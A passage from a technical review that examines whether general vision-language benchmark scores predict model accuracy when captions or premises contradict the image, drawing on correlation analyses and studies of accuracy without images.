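ρ falls to 0.67 among the eight models with the best ordinary scores, compared with 0.86 among the other seven. The drop fits the pattern Zhang and colleagues found in MMBench. But with only eight models, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

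Rank correlation also does not show how large the errors are. A straight line fitted to the 15 models predicts the deceptive score with a typical error of about 10 points. Gemma 4-E4B is 17 points above the line and OmniVinci-9B is 16 points below it. OmniVinci scores 6 points higher than Gemma on ordinary questions but 24 points lower on deceptive ones. Feng and colleagues are therefore right to warn against relying on the general score when choosing between similar models, though their conclusion is too strong for the full range of models.

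Some of the reversals mean little, because the models ranked fifth to eighth on deceptive questions score within one point of each other, and chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about two points. Gemini 2 Flash ranks much higher on deceptive questions than on ordinary ones. The team that built the test removed every question this model answered correctly without the video, which may have lowered its scores. Excluding the model raises ρ only slightly, to 0.89.

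The correlation between MMBench and a separate conflict test would probably be lower than 0.87, because here both kinds of question use the same videos and format and were written by the same AI system. The models' scores on ordinary questions also range widely, from 27% to 68%, which tends to raise a correlation. The 0.87 figure concerns accuracy on conflict questions. Because the deceptive questions have no matching versions without the false premise, we can't tell whether better models lose less accuracy when a premise is false.

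One reason for the agreement is that rejecting a false premise requires following the video. Feng and colleagues tested four of the models on videos with the relevant segments blacked out and muted. The average deceptive score fell from 54.5% to 21.0%, close to the 20.4% expected from guessing. The models' success therefore depended on what they saw and heard, since a general habit of rejecting premises would have worked without that evidence. Better perception should raise both scores, though it may not help a model that perceives the evidence but accepts the false premise anyway.

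### Looking in the right place

To separate seeing the evidence from giving the right answer, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) examined in *VIGOR* whether VLMs attend to the right part of an image when they process a word. They collected 1,000 images and marked the regions that correspond to 3,011 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and spatial relations. They then gave each model an image with a fixed caption and measured the attention from each concept word to each part of the image.

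The metric was average precision, which is high when the parts receiving the most attention are inside the marked region. Random attention scored 5.8, and the best of 26 models scored 31.2. A model can evidently produce a correct description while much of its attention is outside that region, although attention only roughly indicates what a model uses.

Chen and colleagues then compared these attention scores with each model's average on three hallucination tests (HallusionBench, POPE and CRPE), using results from *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The correlation across 16 models was 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and it accounts for about half the variation between models. This suggests models that attend to the right place also tend to hallucinate less. It doesn't show whether general benchmark scores predict hallucination, because the attention score doesn't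 measure accuracy on MMBench or MMMU. The correlation may also not hold for conflict items alone, because the average combines HallusionBench, which contains some conflict items, with POPE, which is not a conflict test.

### Whether hallucination tests agree with one another

The less conflict tests agree with each other, the less well any general score can predict them all. If two conflict tests have a correlation of c, no single score can correlate above √((1 + c)/2) with both. This limit is 0.71 for uncorrelated tests and 0.5 for tests with a correlation of −0.5. In the second case, a general benchmark could still predict one test well, but it would then predict the other badly.

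The 15 models rank similarly on the three deceptive tasks in *TraceAV-Bench*, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.90 to 0.93. The correlations with the ordinary score are 0.84 for invented sounds, 0.79 for invented sights and 0.92 for false stories. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the invented sounds and sights tasks seem to share something that ordinary questions capture less well. Rankings on false stories match those on ordinary questions about as closely as they match those on the other deceptive tasks, perhaps because false stories and ordinary questions both require keeping track of the order of events. But one team made all three deceptive tasks using the same question format, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently built tests would be.

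Independent tests can disagree much more. *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) compared ten measures of hallucination in text across ten language models and averaged the rankings. The measure closest to the average, a version of the question set TruthfulQA, had a correlation of only 0.57 with it, and some had negative correlations, even though each measure was itself part of the average. However, eight of the ten models were built on two base models of the same size, and models this similar are hard to rank consistently.

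*CrossCheckGPT*, which also covers images, ranks models by having several of them check one another's descriptions for errors. Its ranking of nine VLMs had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking based on human checks of the descriptions. The correlation was 0.65 with CHAIR, an established measure of invented objects in captions, and 0.50 with a ranking that combined CHAIR and POPE. The disagreement is considerable given that all these measures concern whether a model reports things that are not in the picture.

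Question format may account for part of it. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models from four families on NegBench, which examines whether models understand negation. They asked each question as multiple choice and also as a separate yes-or-no question for each option. NegBench doesn't test conflict between image and text, but its results can be used to compare the effect of changing the pictures with the effect of changing the format.

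Changing the question format can reorder models far more than changing the pictures. The multiple-choice rankings on the two picture collections have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between the multiple-choice and yes-or-no rankings is 0.77 on the first collection and only 0.19 on the second. On the second collection, LLaVA-1.5-13B ranks eighth of 11 models in multiple choice but first in the yes-or-no format, where it judges each option separately. These correlations were calculated for this report from the accuracies published by Gu and colleagues.

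Image hallucination tests differ in format and scoring. *DreamRealm* includes six tests of perception and hallucination. One is scored by the share of answers that contain a hallucination, and another gives credit for a pair of questions only if the model answers both correctly. Paired scoring, like MMBench's rotation of answer options, penalises fixed answering habits, so two tests with identical questions could rank models differently if they used different scoring rules.

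Campbell and Fiske's method calls for a comparison of formats, which would therefore have to cover several types of conflict. If model rankings agreed across formats but not across types of conflict, researchers would have to use the general score to make a separate prediction for each type.

### What correlations between models cannot settle

Even a high and precise correlation wouldn't explain why the scores are related. Release date is one possible reason, since mixing old and new models raises most correlations, but newer models don't improve on every score. From Gemini 2 Flash to 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, the ordinary score on *TraceAV-Bench* rose from 51.6% to 59.0% and then to 62.3%. The deceptive score fell from 77.9% to 64.9% before rising to 79.8%. Anyone who upgraded from 2 Flash to 2.5 Flash because of its higher ordinary score would have got a model that accepted more false premises.

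Model family may also explain part of the correlation. Five of the 15 models in that comparison are Gemini models, and four of them rank highest on ordinary questions. Family differences cannot explain the whole correlation, because ρ is still 0.87 among the ten open models. Among the five Gemini models ρ is 0.50, but five models are too few to establish much. Model size may account for part of the correlation with hallucination scores. In Chen and colleagues' results, the attention score within the InternVL3.5 family rises from 15.0 at 1 billion parameters to 31.2 at 14 billion.

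Training data is harder to account for because developers often don't disclose it. A company that adds many exam questions and examples of false premises to its data will raise both its MMMU score and its conflict accuracy, although neither improvement caused the other. Another company might add only the exam questions and raise only its MMMU score. Models may also have trained on the tests themselves. Feng and colleagues took their videos mainly from three public benchmarks that draw on YouTube, so some models may have seen those videos before. That could help with both ordinary and deceptive questions and make the two scores agree more closely.

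Comparing models of the same size and age would remove some of these influences but would leave few models to compare. Changing a single model is more informative, and Feng and colleagues provide an example. OmniAgent-RL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that its developers trained to search a video step by step. Its ordinary score was higher than the original model's (55.0% versus 42.1%), but its deceptive score was lower (46.1% versus 56.5%). On questions about invented sounds, it scored 20 points lower than the original. This is the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models, where higher ordinary scores went with higher deceptive scores.

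## How much of a general score can be earned without the image

A correlation across models doesn't show how any one model gets its general score. Researchers can investigate this by testing a model on the same benchmark questions with and without the images. Without the images, the model has only the question, any answer options and what it learned in training, so its accuracy shows how often its language prior is right. The difference between the two scores is how much accuracy the images add.

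Models can answer correctly without the image for several reasons. A question may contain its own answer, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", an example from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024). General knowledge may be enough, or only one option may be plausible. The model may also have seen the question and its answer during training.

### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

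The team that found the dirt-circle question gave six benchmarks to language models that cannot process images. Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of MMMU's validation questions correctly, nearly twice the chance level. The team then tested VLMs with and without the images. Here are four of the results, in per cent:

| Model | MMMU, with image | MMMU, without | MMBench, with image | MMBench, without |
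|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 53.6 | 45.1 | 69.6 | 17.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.2 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 82.4 | 23.9 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 44.8 | 43.6 | 69.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 44.4 | 39.4 | 68.1 | 16.7 |

MMMU and MMBench differ greatly in how much a model can score without the image. Across the ten VLMs in the main results, images added between 1 and 9 points on MMMU and between 45 and 59 points on MMBench. The gap is partly because MMBench rotates the answer options and screens for questions that language models could answer from the text.

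The early 2024 MMMU ranking of the ten models is also almost the same without images as with them (ρ = 0.95). On MMBench the correlation is weaker, at 0.65. The images may still matter on MMMU, because models with more knowledge may also have had better vision.

The team built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions selected from existing benchmarks, to test models only on questions that require images. They discarded every question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly from the text alone, then checked by hand that the remaining questions needed their images. GPT-4V scored highest of the 16 VLMs tested, at 57.1%.

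They also proposed two measures to report with a score. Multi-modal gain is a VLM's accuracy with images minus its accuracy without them. Multi-modal leakage is the amount by which a VLM without images outscores the language model it was built from. A large leakage value suggests that benchmark questions were in the VLM's training data, since adding vision shouldn't help a model when it is given no image.

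In the most striking case, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than Mixtral-8x7B, its underlying language model. But Mixtral's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when the prompt included two example questions, which were added to reduce refusals and formatting errors. About half of the apparent leakage may therefore come from Mixtral's failure to answer in the expected form. The rest could come from leaked questions or from training on similar exam material.

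*MMMU-Pro* applied a similar filter to MMMU. Four language models answered each question ten times without the image. They had to choose an option and could not decline because the image was missing. The team removed a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times. Repeating each question reduces the effect of luck, since a model guessing at random among four options would be right that often on only about 2% of questions. Human experts, helped by GPT-4o, then raised the number of options from four to ten, and a final check left 1,730 questions.

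GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. Some of the second drop is only the loss of lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten. Measured as a share of the range between chance and a perfect score, GPT-4o's result falls from 53% with four options to 47% with ten. This fall of about 6 points is roughly half the raw drop of 10.7 points.

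The filter and the extra options lowered every model's score but hardly changed the ranking. None of the 22 VLMs moved more than two places, and the rank correlation with the original MMMU is 0.99. Any conflict test would therefore correlate with this version about as well as with the original. *MMMU-Pro* also has a version that puts the whole question in a screenshot, which changed some models' ranks more. VILA-1.5-40B, for example, fell from 12th place to 21st.

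### Mirage

Newer models can answer many of the questions that survived these filters. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro and the video tests Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on medical knowledge). In the runs without images, the prompt stayed the same and still told the model to use the image provided. The team summarised each result with a mirage score:

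mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues report that every pairing of model and benchmark had a mirage score above 50%, which means that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added.

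For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of questions each model answered correctly without images. These counts give the following results, in per cent except for the added accuracy, which is in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Model | With image | Without image | Added by image | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 63 |
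| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 55 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 49 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 47 |

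The claim about every pairing is wrong for two of the nine rows, Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, where the image added more to the score than the model earned without it. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so a higher score with images doesn't have to come from better use of the text.

Guessing inflates the mirage score too. VQA-RAD's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guesses gets about 50% right, images can add at most another 50 points, and a mirage score above 50% is almost guaranteed. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question. Correcting for guessing on that basis gives GPT-5.1 an accuracy of about 31% without images and 68% with them. By this estimate, the image contributes more than the text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text still contributes more, with a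 corrected accuracy of 33% without images and 57% with them.

A model can score high on a multimodal benchmark without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the text of 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier VLMs it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

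Simply running a model without the images can miss such patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers look for them before release by training a text-only model on part of the benchmark and checking how well it answers the rest. This also gives each question a bias score, which helps designers decide what to rewrite or remove.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues it doesn't use when guessing openly, so tests that ask for a guess underestimate how much a model can score without the image. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The new prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts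 differed in more than one way.

Models seldom point out that an image is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 recent models answered 35.5% of science questions correctly with images and 21.0% without them. When the models had no image, only 9.2% of their replies mentioned the missing evidence.

### Removing the questions models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a cleaning method that removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. With three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. The three-quarters removed may overstate how much of the benchmark needs no image, because if three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be correct on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of questions. Unlike the MMMU-Pro filter, B-Clean doesn't repeat questions to separate knowledge from luck.

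The model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and ended up within two points of each other. The team takes these changes as a sign that answers without visual evidence had inflated the original rankings, but with only 428 and 514 questions left, chance could easily produce such a swap. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

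The results on the cleaned MicroVQA may be more relevant to conflict. The cleaned set contains only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. GPT-5.1 may have favored the same wrong answers even when it had the image, but the remaining questions may also just be harder or have faulty answer keys.

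Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) made a similar count in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They gave five models 4,751 questions from ten datasets, and at least one model was right without the image on 46% of them. The team cautions that luck affects this figure. The share was 61% for multiple-choice questions, but if all five models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 70%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions other than yes-or-no ones, so the share for those, 17.5%, is more informative.

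The average benefit of the image varied widely between datasets. Images raised accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM by only about one point (the rounded scores are 41% and 43%), but raised it from 12% to 89% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. A high DocVQA score is therefore much better evidence that a model can read an image than a high MedXpertQA-MM score, but it isn't evidence of what the model would do if a typed summary contradicted the scan.

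### When removing the image costs more

On some benchmarks, models lose most of their accuracy without images. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) built *KMMMU* from Korean exam questions and tested two models on 627 of them, which appear to be the hardest subset. Removing the images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Both models kept less than half of their accuracy, whereas models in *Mirage* kept 70–80% on average.

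How Lee and colleagues chose the questions explains at least part of the difference. They started with about 68,000 questions, removed those that any of four VLMs answered correctly with the image, and then used three more models to select the hardest subset. A model that can answer a question from the text alone can usually also answer it with the image, so this process removed many text-answerable questions along with the easy visual ones. The results show that designers can make a test on which images matter more, but not that these models rely on images more in general.

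Even here, GPT-5 Mini answered 60 questions correctly without the image. Lee and colleagues inspected these questions. In some, the text gave the decisive conditions, and in others the model could eliminate options or rely on knowledge of the subject.

Contamination, meaning that test questions were in a model's training data, is harder to detect. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to those tests. Lee and colleagues gave models the first 35% of a question and asked them to complete it. They found little sign of memorised text, but GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro mostly refused, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model has memorised the question.

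High accuracy without images isn't proof of contamination. *VMMU* (2025) tested commercial VLMs on Vietnamese exam questions without the visual evidence, and they averaged 51.5%, about twice the 25.9% expected by chance. It attributes this to ordinary test-taking, such as ruling out options. The cause matters for prediction because subject knowledge may help a model notice that a caption is implausible, whereas a memorised answer raises the benchmark score but doesn't help on a new item where image and text conflict.

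### Diagnosing individual questions

Overall scores don't show which questions need the image. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort questions into four types in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* A visual-dominant question can be answered from the image alone, a textual-dominant one from the text alone, a redundant one from either, and a synergistic one only from both. Their example of a redundant question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted.

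Their method first estimates from the content of each item how the useful information is divided between image and text. It then adjusts this estimate using models' answers under four conditions: with neither source, the image only, the text only, and both. If the estimated chances of a correct answer are p₀, pᵥ, pₜ and pᵥₜ, the four types get these scores:

- redundant: min(pᵥ, pₜ) − p₀
- visual-dominant: pᵥ − max(pₜ, p₀)
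- textual-dominant: pₜ − max(pᵥ, p₀)
- synergistic: pᵥₜ − max(pᵥ, pₜ)

The highest score determines a question's type. Suppose models answer the Wyoming question correctly 25% of the time with neither source, 85% with only the map, 90% with only the text and 95% with both. The redundant score is then 0.60 and no other score exceeds 0.05, so the question is classed as redundant.

To check the method, the team had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The method matched the human labels on 61% of questions on average, but only 55% on MMMU, where random assignment would match 25%. Just comparing models' raw accuracy under the four conditions gave 50% agreement on MMMU. The method can therefore describe a benchmark roughly, but it misclassifies too many questions to decide which ones to keep. The team warns that the results depend on the models used, since models that have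 trouble interpreting contingency tables may make the image seem less informative than it is.

Redundant questions do not show which source a model prefers. A model that uses the map and one that does not both answer "Cheyenne". Their answers would differ only if the text named one state and the map highlighted another.

### Equal scores, different conflict accuracy

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 redundant questions, meaning that the text contains a cue pointing to the correct answer and the image shows the same answer. Answers are free-form, so guessing earns nothing. Three models each answer the same 80 questions correctly. Model P uses only the text cue, and model Q uses only the image. Model R can use either, but relies on the image whenever there is one.

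The testers then change every text cue so that it points to a wrong answer, and the image decides what is correct. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without image | Conflict accuracy | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (text only) | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Q (image only) | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| R (either, prefers image) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

P and Q have the same headline score, but P fails every conflict item, while Q's accuracy does not drop on them. Testing without the image would distinguish P from Q, but not from R, which matches P's scores both with and without the image yet has very different conflict accuracy. Real models will usually fall between these extremes, and may rely on the text for some questions and the image for others.

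Model R shows why a high mirage score doesn't prove that a model ignores images. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 44.6% without, so, apart from luck, the image made the difference on at least 36.4% of the questions. Its mirage score of 55% is therefore an upper limit on the share of its correct answers that came without help from the image, and the true share may be much smaller. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

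There is a theoretical reason why training may produce models like P. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images, using the standard training loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The difference between their losses is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. This proves that such a model could achieve a good loss on such data, not that training actually produces one.

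Experiments with wrong images suggest that models' answers depend partly on what the image shows. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with an all-black image, an unrelated image, or a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The model answered as if the image supported the question 74% of the time with the black image, but only 24% with the unrelated image and 38% with the wrong image of the right kind. Otherwise, it mostly pointed out the problem or described what the image actually showed. A test with no image can therefore exaggerate how often a model would ignore a real one.

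Recognising that evidence is missing also seems to be a different skill from resolving a contradiction. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. After training, it answered 5% of MMStar questions with such images as if the image were valid, down from 38%. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes some conflict items, barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.7%.

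A large benefit from images does not guarantee high accuracy when image and text conflict. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% with images and 55.2% without, so it used the images, but the text did not contradict them. A model can rely on the image when the text leaves the answer open and still follow a caption that states a false answer.

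## Experiments with false text beside the image

Researchers can measure how often false text misleads a model by adding a false statement to questions on which they already know the model's accuracy without it. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 5,500 questions of four kinds. The questions are about everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 collection), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematical figures (MathVista) and the brands that webpages belong to.

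GPT-4o received the image, the question and the right answer, and wrote two short descriptions with similar sentence structure to use as the added text. One contained enough information to answer the question correctly without the image, and the other led to a wrong answer. A third condition used unrelated passages from Wikipedia. For the webpages, the text was the page's HTML code, and the false version contained another brand's name, as the code of a phishing site might. The prompt included a warning that the text could contain errors.

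To check the descriptions, the team gave them to three models without the images. GPT-4o answered 90% of the VQAv2 questions correctly from the matching descriptions and 18% from the false ones, so the false text was usually, but not always, enough to produce a wrong answer. Here are the results on photographs and documents for all ten models, in per cent:

| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, false text | DocVQA, clean | DocVQA, false text |
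|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 64.0 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 78.2 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 69.4 | 38.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
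| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 68.8 | 40.2 |

### How the rankings change

On VQAv2, clean accuracy says almost nothing about conflict accuracy. Claude Sonnet ranks ninth of ten on the clean questions and second with false text, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B falls from fourth to ninth. On the other three tasks the two rankings agree much better. The table gives rank correlations, which Deng and colleagues do not report but which follow from their published accuracies:

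| Task | Clean and conflict accuracy | Clean accuracy and retention | MathVista clean accuracy and conflict accuracy on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.04 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| DocVQA | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MathVista | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Webpage brands | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The near-zero correlation on VQAv2 comes from mixing two groups of models. The six open models average 80% on the clean questions and 41% with false text, while the four proprietary models average 66% and 54%. Within each group, models that score higher on the clean questions also tend to score higher with false text (ρ is 0.54 for the open models and 0.80 for the proprietary ones). One possible reason for the open models' high clean scores is that VQAv2 rewards short answers in its annotators' wording, and a model can learn this style from similar questions without getting better at interpreting images.

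The last column is more useful to someone who has only a headline score, because developers often report MathVista. Clean accuracy on MathVista correlates at about 0.8 or more with conflict accuracy on all four tasks, and at 0.82 with retention on VQAv2 and on DocVQA. For these models, accuracy on this hard general test predicts resistance to false captions on photographs far better than clean accuracy on the same photographs does.

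With only ten models, however, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.6 to 0.65 for the correlation of 0.04. The sample also includes three sizes of one model and ranges from small open models to the best proprietary ones of the time, which tends to raise correlations.

The same data allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's check. Conflict accuracies on the four tasks correlate with one another at 0.54 to 0.89 (mean 0.69) and with clean MathVista accuracy at 0.79 to 0.87. In this sample, conflict scores therefore correlate with a general test at least as strongly as with each other, so there is little reason to treat resistance to false text as a separate ability.

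### Instructions, model size and text order

Deng and colleagues also measure which source a model prefers. They keep only the items on which its answer from the image alone differs from its answer from the text alone, and calculate

text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

This ratio excludes answers that match neither the image nor the text. With false text on VQAv2, it ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet to 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was only 29%, but its accuracy still fell by 35 points, which suggests that the false text also led it to give wrong answers that did not come from the text.

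Telling models which source to use had little effect. Changing the prompt from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Asking models to focus on the image raised conflict accuracy on VQAv2 by about four points for Qwen2-VL-7B and six for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Increasing model size helped more. LLaVA-NeXT's text preference under false text fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 74% at 13 billion and 68% at 34 billion, but the largest model still preferred the text in about two-thirds of the cases that the ratio counts. Phi-3.5 relied more on text placed before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. Two teams using the same captions could therefore get different conflict scores if they ordered the text and image differently.

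Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from training mostly on text. In their analysis, the upper limit on a model's expected error includes a penalty for the mismatch between text-only data and data with images. The penalty's weight is N/(N + M) for tasks with images and M/(N + M) for text-only tasks, where N is the number of text-only examples and M the number with images. With nine text-only examples for each one with an image, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The analysis limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't prove that a model will follow a false caption.

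### Conflicts built from MMMU questions

*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) has the most direct link to a headline benchmark because it builds its 3,768 test instances from questions in MMMU and the chart test ChartQA. Its Cross-Modal Conflict Benchmark, or CMC-Bench, imitates a system that retrieves documents and images before answering. It has four types of conflict: factual, temporal, entity (for example, the wrong company) and granularity (the wrong level of detail).

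Each type can appear under four evidence conditions. In the first, the aligned condition, the image and text both support the right answer. In the second, only the image does. In the third, only the text does, because the image is wrong or swapped. In the fourth, neither does. A model that always follows the image would do well in the second condition and fail in the third, so a fixed preference for one source isn't enough to do well in both.

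Conflict lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 percentage points compared with aligned evidence. Catapang found that models often favoured one kind of source instead of judging which was right. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer 31.7% of conflict items, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers to 51.9%. Both failures lower accuracy, but they have very different consequences for someone who relies on the answers.

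CMC-Bench shows that MMMU questions become much harder when the evidence conflicts. It can't show whether MMMU scores predict performance under conflict, because Catapang tested only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models would still match perfectly one time in 24, and their rank correlation (ρ) would be at least 0.8 one time in six. Even a perfect correlation would therefore be weak evidence. Testing 20 or 30 models from separate families on the same instances would be much more informative.

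The aligned condition also differs from an ordinary MMMU question because its text supports the right answer. The difference in scores between the aligned condition and a conflict condition therefore reflects both the loss of helpful text and the harm from false text.

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, have a similar baseline, but their results make it possible to separate the two effects. They asked four open models 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs. The clean version came with a caption containing the answer, and the conflict version replaced that answer with a similar wrong one, such as a neighbouring colour. They also tested a rule that falls back on the model's image-only answer whenever the document changes it. Accuracy under that rule is simply accuracy from the image alone, which gives the middle column here, in per cent:

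| Model | True document | Image alone | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2 | 74 | 44 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9 | 75 | 32 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5 | 68 | 24 |

All four models score within two points of one another with a true document. The three larger ones are also within about two points of one another on the image alone, but they are spread over 22 points with a false document. Models with almost the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly when image and text conflict. This matters for anyone choosing among today's top models on MMMU-Pro, whose scores are also close. The drop with a false document is much smaller when measured from the image-only score than from the true-document score. For InternVL3-8B, it is 19 points instead of 39.

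False documents misled Gemini 3.8 Flash despite its 89% score on MMMU-Pro. On 500 of the questions, its accuracy fell from 96.8% with a true document to 60.2% with a false one, and 33.8% of its answers repeated the false claim.

Even a high following rate doesn't always mean that a model followed the text. Basavaraj and Chandel paired items with the image and text swapped. For example, one item might show a bus with a document about a truck, and the other a truck with a document about a bus. If a model answers "bus" both times, its answer matches the text once and the image once, so it probably prefers that answer regardless of either. Models gave the same answer to both items in 28% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model. A test with only one item from each pair would count some of these answers as text-following.

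### False claims about scientific figures

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models on 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from research papers. The description score starts at 100 and falls with each error or omission that a GPT-4o judge finds when comparing the model's description with an expert's.

The team measured resistance to false claims in two ways. For 100 figures, it altered the caption to include two or three false statements and checked whether the model's description agreed with the caption or the figure. For all 250 figures, it also asked questions with hidden problems. Some mentioned a chart element that didn't exist, some stated a value 20–30% too high or low, and some asked for information the chart couldn't provide. A model got full credit for rejecting the premise or saying that the information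 was missing, and half credit for hedging. The results are as follows:

| Model | Description score (0–100) | Resistance to misleading questions (0–1) | Resistance to false captions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
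| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For false claims, Oamen and colleagues' results suggest that quality predicts behaviour, although the paper presents them as evidence that it doesn't. The description score has a rank correlation of 0.95 with each kind of resistance, and even with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.99. The paper's strongest contrast comes from a test of missing evidence rather than conflict, which blurred a label so that nobody could recover it. When asked about the label, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%.

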